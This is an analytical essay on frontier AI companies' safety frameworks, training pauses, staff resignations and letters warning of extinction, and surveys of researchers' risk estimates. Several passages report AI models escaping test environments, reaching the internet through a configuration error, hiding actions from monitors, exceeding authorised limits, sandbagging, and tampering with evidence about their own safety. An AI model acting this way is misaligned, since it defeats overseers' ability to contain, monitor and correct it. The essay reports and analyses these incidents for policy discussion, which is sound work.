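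| Harm in view | "Existential threats" or the destabilising of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity |
| Response to a crossed threshold | A strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, though Anthropic does not promise one whatever its rivals do | Safeguards before release and, at the top level, during development | A review of the safety case before release |

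Only Anthropic's definition mentions existential threats. OpenAI's threshold is far lower, and a model would presumably cross it long before it was able to kill everyone. But a company can fully comply with either policy without estimating the chance of extinction. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and OpenAI for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and neither sets a numerical limit. Aircraft regulators, by contrast, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

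Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are the CB-1 and CB-2 levels in its system cards. Its sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly do something irreversible to make a later catastrophe more likely. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind models used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

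A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding test because it means fitting two years of growth into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

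Anthropic may be getting close to its policy's threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. This measure is narrower than the policy's, and AI was already doing some of the work in the baseline year, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

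The frameworks do not always match what company leaders say in public about the dangers. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Amodei has warned of agents taking over the internet. In April 2025 OpenAI put several warning signs of loss of control into a research category, for which it was still developing tests. These signs included models copying themselves, undermining safeguards or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* does set risk tiers for loss of control, as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four dangers.

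None of the three frameworks has a threshold for job losses, biased decisions or emotional dependence on chatbots. Anthropic says it deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and that it wants the framework to stay focused on catastrophe. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets several tests, including that the harm would be severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Mass unemployment would probably be neither sudden nor irreversible, because it would build up over years and governments could respond. OpenAI may still care about it, but no level of unemployment would oblige the company to hold back a model.

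### What happened when a model reached the top level

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI does not release one until it has put safeguards in place. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so safeguards must also apply during development.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it to a limited group two days later, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This followed the framework, which promises stronger safeguards and a restricted launch at the Critical level but does not require OpenAI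 to stop.

Fortune (2025) reported that the policy also lets OpenAI consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains, according to an update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

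### Anthropic's February rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The company had warned that it might revise the policy if rivals made no similar promises, and version 3.0 dropped the commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

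It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

What remains of the pledge depends on Anthropic's rivals, and applies only once models are capable enough to cross the research threshold:

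- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are being careful, it will match them, and delay if necessary.

These conditions do not cover a case Anthropic thinks likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case it promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing", though it must also explain its decision. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the reasoning. In other cases the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

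In exchange, Anthropic added public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI gave the rewritten policy a mixed review. It valued the extra transparency, though most of the information still comes from Anthropic, and thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it would not keep. But it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

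GovAI is right that a promise is worthless if the company will break it under pressure. But an unconditional promise gives rivals and governments some assurance about what one company will do, which is hard to get from a policy whose strictest terms depend on what others do.

### Do the frameworks claim too much confidence?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, objects to the whole approach, arguing that the frameworks imply a confidence that nobody has grounds for. A policy of the form "when a model can do X, we will add safeguard Y" works only if tests reveal X in time and Y is enough. A company can check both conditions when the safeguard is a filter on questions about viruses, but it may be unable to check either when the system is cleverer than its makers.

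Anthropic concedes much of this in its documents. In its policy, the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2024 it also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they might have underestimated what the model could do.

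Anthropic has responded to such doubts by replacing fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement for arguments that its systems are safe. It says these arguments must meet very high standards when AI systems may have produced or manipulated much of the evidence. This makes the policy more honest, but it does not answer MIRI's objection. If nobody knows how to make a strong argument that a superintelligence is safe, a policy that requires one should lead to a halt, but the February rewrite removed the promise to halt in most circumstances.

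Amodei answers the objection more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this an "operational excellence" theory and thinks Amodei asserts it without arguing for it, though thezvi agrees that good practice solves most of the problems with today's systems. MIRI's criticism concerns later systems, and good results so far are only weak evidence about those.

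### The argument for building it anyway

Amodei writes that the "haunting question" in his early years in AI was whether to work in the field at all. If he thinks the technology might kill everyone, the obvious course would be to stay out. The case for building it has four premises:

1. Others will build it regardless.
2. A careful company at the front can study the danger and set standards that others follow.
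3. Democracies must not fall behind authoritarian states.
4. The benefits are too large to give up.

Amodei stated the first and third most strongly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refuses to follow it, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would keep going.

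The first premise, that others will build it, is well supported for any single company. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one of them closed tomorrow, the frontier would move on with little delay. The premise is much weaker for the American companies as a group, because they are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If they agreed to, they could use part of that time for safety work and still be ahead. The premise is also partly a prediction about what other companies will do, and those companies are making the same prediction about each other. If each would stop provided the rest did, the premise is true only because they have no way to agree.

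The third premise assumes that whoever is ahead controls what they have built. An American system that escaped human control would be no safer for having come from a democracy. A lead also counts for little if a rival government can copy the model. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends security that would defeat the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but it does not promise to reach that standard alone. The premise is strongest when AI is powerful enough to decide a conflict but still controllable. A dictatorship that built such a system first could do lasting harm, and Amodei is right to include this among the dangers.

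If AI will cure diseases, delaying it means more people die. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the eight billion people alive. The delay would still be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more, and thinks a year of safety work would remove even a tenth of it, should therefore favour the delay. This argument is for slowing every company down, because the world gains little safety if one waits while the rest carry on.

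### Does one more careful competitor slow the race or speed it up?

The second premise matters most, because a careful company might make its rivals safer or might make them hurry. A small model separates the two effects. Let r be the chance of disaster if one of the existing companies builds the first superintelligence. A more careful company joins. It has a chance q of getting there first, and its system would carry a lower risk c, which includes any corners it cuts to keep up. Its arrival also changes the risk from the other companies by an amount d. The overall risk goes from r to

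q × c + (1 − q) × (r + d)

and this is an improvement only if

q × (r − c) > (1 − q) × d

Suppose the others' risk, r, is 20%, the careful company's risk, c, is 10%, and its chance of winning, q, is one in three. Joining then reduces the overall risk as long as it raises the others' risk by less than 5 percentage points. If the careful company is only slightly safer, with c at 18%, the limit falls to 1 point. If its example makes the others more careful, the change in their risk, d, is negative, and joining helps even when the company has little chance of winning.

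Amodei thinks d is negative. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which good practice spreads because it attracts customers and staff. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. The frameworks are better evidence that practices spread, since other developers adopted their own after Anthropic published the first.

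thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once. To influence its rivals it has to build superintelligence as fast as they do, and this encourages them to hurry as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, which in the model means that c is close to r. He also points out that a company could set an example from second place.

His view has some historical support. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, set up xAI in 2023. The founders of each new company meant to do better than the last, and they turned a field with one dominant laboratory into a race between several. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the size of the effect is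 unknown.

The history of the frameworks, though, suggests that a careful company raises its competitors' standards when the measures are easy to adopt, but that competition weakens standards that require a larger sacrifice. Competitors copied the easy measures, such as publishing a policy and running tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic both added exceptions to their commitments to withhold a model, which is a larger sacrifice, based on what their rivals might do.

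### From "untenable" to "we must pace the frontier"

In 2026 both Amodei and OpenAI moved towards slowing down. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello, and described AI as moving at lightning speed. If governments cannot be hurried, the alternative is to slow the technology, which he proposed in September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". (This essay is separate from "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from laboratory staff.) According to the news agency ANI, the essay set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

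OpenAI had already begun to pause training after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Part of the training stopped for two weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models.

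This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. They succeeded in several ways, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a harder route.

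The outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research had also examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and in October they reported several weaknesses. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted.

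At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving it is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause in training, because the company gave up a launch that customers and competitors were expecting.

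By November some of these emergency measures had become routine. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases. It also says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on containment, which had failed at least twice that year.

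### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay, announcing that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

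His position had changed less than the headlines suggested. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade him. In January he also ruled out slowing down substantially, but he now thinks the industry has to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

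Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" for a fast-moving industry. It is between 12% and 23% of the six to twelve months by which he thinks American companies lead Chinese ones. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, replies that nobody can check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It does accept that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It also points out that the company kept releasing new models throughout the autumn.

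Anthropic is trying a second restriction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The restriction targets the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, but much research serves both safety and capability, and Anthropic itself decides which projects are exempt.

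Amodei wants the law to go further by requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and by banning the training or deployment of models beyond certain capabilities unless safety has kept up. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. If the wait applied to each new generation of models and Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations. But at least among American companies, a law would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge in February, because none of them could gain by being less careful than the others.

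### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for common standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as people gained confidence in safety techniques, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each one. The Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) says the two men believe that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. This goes further than the usual argument from misalignment, because it means solving alignment would not be enough.

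To enforce such a limit, somebody has to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity, where lower is better, is 4. This is the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

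Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and tends to fall as models improve. But even Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its score. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because those figures come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

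OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic gave much the same reason for rewriting its policy in February.

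## What people inside the laboratories believe

The most prominent warning of September 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with no say in company policy. He had spent three years researching pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

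Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduces most of Coxon's thread. Coxon expected superhuman systems soon that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources of their own. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who chose sensible phrases for the press expressed fear in private. He thought many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were sure that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build such systems first.

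These claims are hard to reconcile, because if many people at OpenAI have not grasped the stakes, "the people building AI" cannot all be afraid of dying by 2030. Coxon's account suggests that opinion inside the companies is divided.

Coxon was more hopeful about remedies. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American companies more likely, though preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. Stanciuc also notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but never called it fake.

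Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would later lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His evidence therefore mostly concerns what his colleagues thought, and he had known those at Anthropic for only four months.

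Staff there must stay six months before they own any of the shares they are promised, so he left with none. He still holds OpenAI shares, which would presumably lose value if governments did what he wants.

### Colleagues and employers respond

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon had given an earlier date but no probability. The 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade that Altman discussed a few days later seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

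Hubinger agreed only in part. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", which seems to conflict with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. But he admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He wrote that the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI, and said that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

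Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said researchers have methods that can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but none that can robustly align them. He described the plan, in so far as there is one, as making AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's. He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

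His remark about seniority has attracted attention because senior people may be more worried as a result of knowing more about what is coming. But at a company as young as Anthropic, many senior people joined early, when it was small and known mainly for its concern about safety, so they might have been just as worried when they arrived.

Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* lists nine people, including Coxon, who spoke out within 72 hours. Six still worked for a frontier developer: three at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Andreas Kirsch, the Google DeepMind employee, wondered whether his post would "get me into (more) trouble".

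Neither company publicly disputed what its staff had written. Ghaffary quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that the firm had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks and wanted a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to Pachocki's essay, published two days before Coxon resigned, and to the training OpenAI had already paused. Neither company said how many employees shared Coxon's fears.

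### Earlier warnings from staff

Coxon's argument was an old one. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement about safety since 2023. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. A year later Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

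In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them did not give their names. They included human extinction among the dangers, as a possible result of losing control of autonomous AI, but their requests were about freedom of speech. They wanted companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk;
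- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
- allow open criticism;
- refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter came weeks after the news that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, with shares they had already earned at stake. OpenAI said it would not enforce those agreements. Staff statements from before then may leave out criticism, because some of the people best placed to criticise OpenAI had a large financial reason to say nothing.

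### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that laboratory staff published on 28 July, two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories say that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and they see "a real risk" that AI then advances faster than people can understand or control it. They argue that the world may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

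The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now, nor does it mention extinction. News reports have sometimes made it sound stronger. KEYT, a California television station, reported that the signatories wanted the government to regulate AI, rein in Big Tech and slow the pace. Someone who thinks AI is developing at the right speed could sign the actual text, as long as they want the option to slow it later.

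The open letter's organisers seem to have gained many signatures by asking for so little, and thezvi admired this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He would have preferred more explicit language about existential risk, but he saw that people could support the request without endorsing any particular view of the danger. He also thought the letter showed that many employees were "terrified" of what might happen next. The signatures cannot show that, because employees could sign without sharing that fear.

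Some signatories left comments giving different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a mindless race without assurances that the technology would serve the public. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, expected "unprecedented social and safety risks". A person could sign for any of these reasons and still think extinction very unlikely.

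akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 signatories.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

By September the number of signatories had risen above 1,300, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Besides safety researchers, the launch list included people who trained models and built infrastructure, a recruiter, a salesman and a content producer.

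The letter had support from company leaders, at least at the two companies with the most signatures. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and both companies responded approvingly. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* names Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as the two nonprofits behind the campaign. Their support probably also made it easier to reach people at rival firms.

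An employee who signed was therefore often agreeing with the boss, which makes the signature weaker evidence of private alarm. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, presumably because they thought signing openly might harm them.

The signatures from Meta are perhaps the most surprising. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, and its chief AI scientist at the time ridiculed fears of existential risk. Three years later, his successors in the company's research leadership signed a request for a way to slow AI down, although it was much milder than the 2023 statement.

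### Nanda and Christiano

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, has collected videos of people from the laboratories describing their worries. One is Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had signed both letters and gives a figure of at least 10%. People who agree to be filmed for such a project are likely to be worried already, so the videos are useful for learning what worried staff think and why, but much less useful for estimating how many staff are worried.

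Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and has advised the US government, was appointed to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the day after Coxon's resignation. In his statement on joining, he criticised the organisation, which new directors seldom do. He wrote that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

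The word "now" suggests that Christiano had changed his view of how soon this might happen. That makes his statement more informative than one from someone who has said the same thing for years, though he has worked on this problem for most of his career and was never likely to dismiss it. He did not give a probability, and he was writing about loss of control rather than extinction.

### Insiders who doubt the warnings

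Some current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind told the BBC that claims about AI causing human extinction are vague and lack any account of how AI would kill everyone.

Coxon's thread is open to this criticism because he moves from systems that can hack anything and acquire resources to the belief that they could kill everyone, without saying what happens in between. Hubinger and Marks explain more, describing AI that builds its own successors and training methods that cannot be relied on to make those successors safe. This shows how people might lose control, but neither post explains why everyone would then die.

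Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on months of conversations with dozens of people inside AI companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". Its editors thought it would be reckless to ignore the warnings, but also called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

People who share Coxon's fears usually reply that nobody can predict the moves of a cleverer opponent. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster does not know how he will lose, but he can be confident that he will. But that confidence comes from a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and there is no such record for superintelligence. The rules of chess also give the two players opposite aims, whereas the aims of a future AI system are part of what the sceptics dispute.

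The sceptics have good reason to object to a confident forecast that gives no mechanism. Their objection is weaker against someone who says only that the risk is too large to accept. An engineer can refuse to certify a bridge because the calculations are missing, without knowing which beam would fail. But an engineer also knows roughly how often badly designed bridges collapse, and Hubinger has no comparable failure rate to support "more than 10%" rather than 1%.

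The lack of a mechanism for extinction would also matter less if the early steps of one began to appear, as some arguably did in the Hugging Face break-in. Worried staff could explain the danger much more specifically if later agents kept running for months on computers their developer could not reach. If years of more capable models passed without any such incident, the sceptics' case would be stronger.

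Some scepticism about extinction is not reassuring. In a podcast interview summarised by Qureshi, a writer who studies the culture of the laboratories describes a small group of researchers with "successionist-lite" views. They do not much mind whether humans or AI systems run the future, or would even prefer the AI systems. Such a researcher might agree with Coxon about where AI is heading and see no reason to resign.

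### Who speaks and who stays silent

None of these letters, resignations and interviews measures what laboratory staff believe, because the people in them chose to take part. Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees and a share w of them are seriously worried about extinction. If a fraction a of the worried staff speak publicly, and a fraction b of the others do, then the worried share of the people the public hears is

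wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

Suppose 28 employees speak, 20 of them worried and eight not. Very different companies could produce exactly those 28 voices.

| Worried staff | Chance that a worried person speaks | Chance that another person speaks | Worried share of those heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 4% | 1.6% | 71% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 2.5% | 4% | 71% |

Worried people are a minority who speak out often in the first company, and a large majority who mostly keep quiet in the last. Nobody can tell the two companies apart without knowing a and b, and nobody has measured either.

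There are reasons to think a is the larger. People who expect a catastrophe have a reason to warn others, while those who don't have little reason to post about it and none to resign in protest. Reporters also look for people with something alarming to say. Safety researchers have a professional reason to write about the subject, because their job is to look for ways models might go wrong. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all do such work. Coxon did not, so his testimony is a useful exception.

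Other pressures discourage worried employees from speaking out. Qureshi reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so an employee who helped bring about a ban on better models would risk a fortune. Colleagues and future employers may not welcome a public accusation either. At Anthropic, social pressure may instead keep employees who dismiss these dangers quiet, because its leaders talk about them constantly.

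People also choose their employers partly by what they believe. Two companies might each have 1,000 employees, 300 of them worried. If 100 worried employees move from the first to the second, and 100 unworried employees move the other way, the worried share becomes 20% at the first and 40% at the second, though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Leike, who left OpenAI complaining about its safety culture, was working at Anthropic when he signed the July letter. The large number of signatures from Anthropic may partly reflect whom it attracts.

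Some of this testimony also comes from the same people. At least five of Zeteo's nine had signed the July letter, including Coxon and Hubinger, and so had Marks. Treating the letter, the resignation and the replies as separate evidence therefore counts some people two or three times.

They also influenced one another. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that this may be an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. The original claim can be true, but once a few respected colleagues have spoken, others find it easier to join in, which can make agreement look much wider than it is.

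The sceptics who spoke to the BBC also selected themselves. They may be more sceptical than most insiders, or typical of a large group that rarely talks to reporters. Former employees on either side can speak more freely than current ones, but the models and safety work they knew may have changed since they left.

### A poll of 23 employees

No representative survey of staff at the frontier developers appears to have been published. The closest is a survey by Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up rather than a frontier developer, which asked its own employees about extinction in April 2023 and received 23 responses.

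The median estimate was a 70% chance that failure to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median rose to 80%. One person rejected the premise. The means were lower than the medians, at 59% and 71%, because a minority gave much smaller numbers.

These figures are several times Hubinger's "more than 10%", but the questions were different. Conjecture's employees could count outcomes in which humanity survived but was disempowered, and the catastrophe could happen at any time in the future. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 300 years could have answered 90%, though the organisers suspected most people were thinking of this century.

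The small number of responses is also less of a problem than it looks, because Conjecture was a small company. But people joined it to work on preventing this particular disaster, under a founder who was himself very pessimistic. High numbers are therefore much less surprising there than they would be among Meta's engineers, and they are little evidence of what a product team at Google believes.

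A useful survey would draw a random sample from the staff lists of several developers, including people who sell the products and run the data centres, and would report researchers' answers separately. An outside organisation would have to run it and guarantee anonymity, since few employees would tell their employer that its main product might kill everyone, or that its chief executive's fears were unfounded. The questions would have to distinguish extinction from loss of control and specify a date by which either might happen. Most importantly, the organisers would have to publish how many people declined to answer. If only 15% of a company's staff replied and all of them were worried, the true share of worried staff could be anything from 15% to 100%.

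## What surveys of AI researchers find

AI researchers in general are much easier to survey than staff at AI companies. Their papers give their names and often their email addresses, so anyone can contact thousands of them, but outsiders cannot get a company's staff list. Most claims about what "AI experts" think about extinction risk therefore come from surveys of people who publish papers.

These researchers are a poor stand-in for insiders. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Other surveys find respondents through conferences where frontier developers have been publishing less. Academics rarely see a model before its release, and many doubt that current methods lead to human-level AI. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement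 of Artificial Intelligence, cited in the same paper, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who think this have less reason to join a company that plans to scale up those approaches.

### A median of 5%, then 10%

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered payment, typically $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% (2,778 people) took part.

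The survey had three versions of its extinction question. About half the respondents got the general one, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The rest got one of two variants, one about humans being unable to control AI and the other limited to the next 100 years.

| Wording in 2023 | Median | Mean |
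|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

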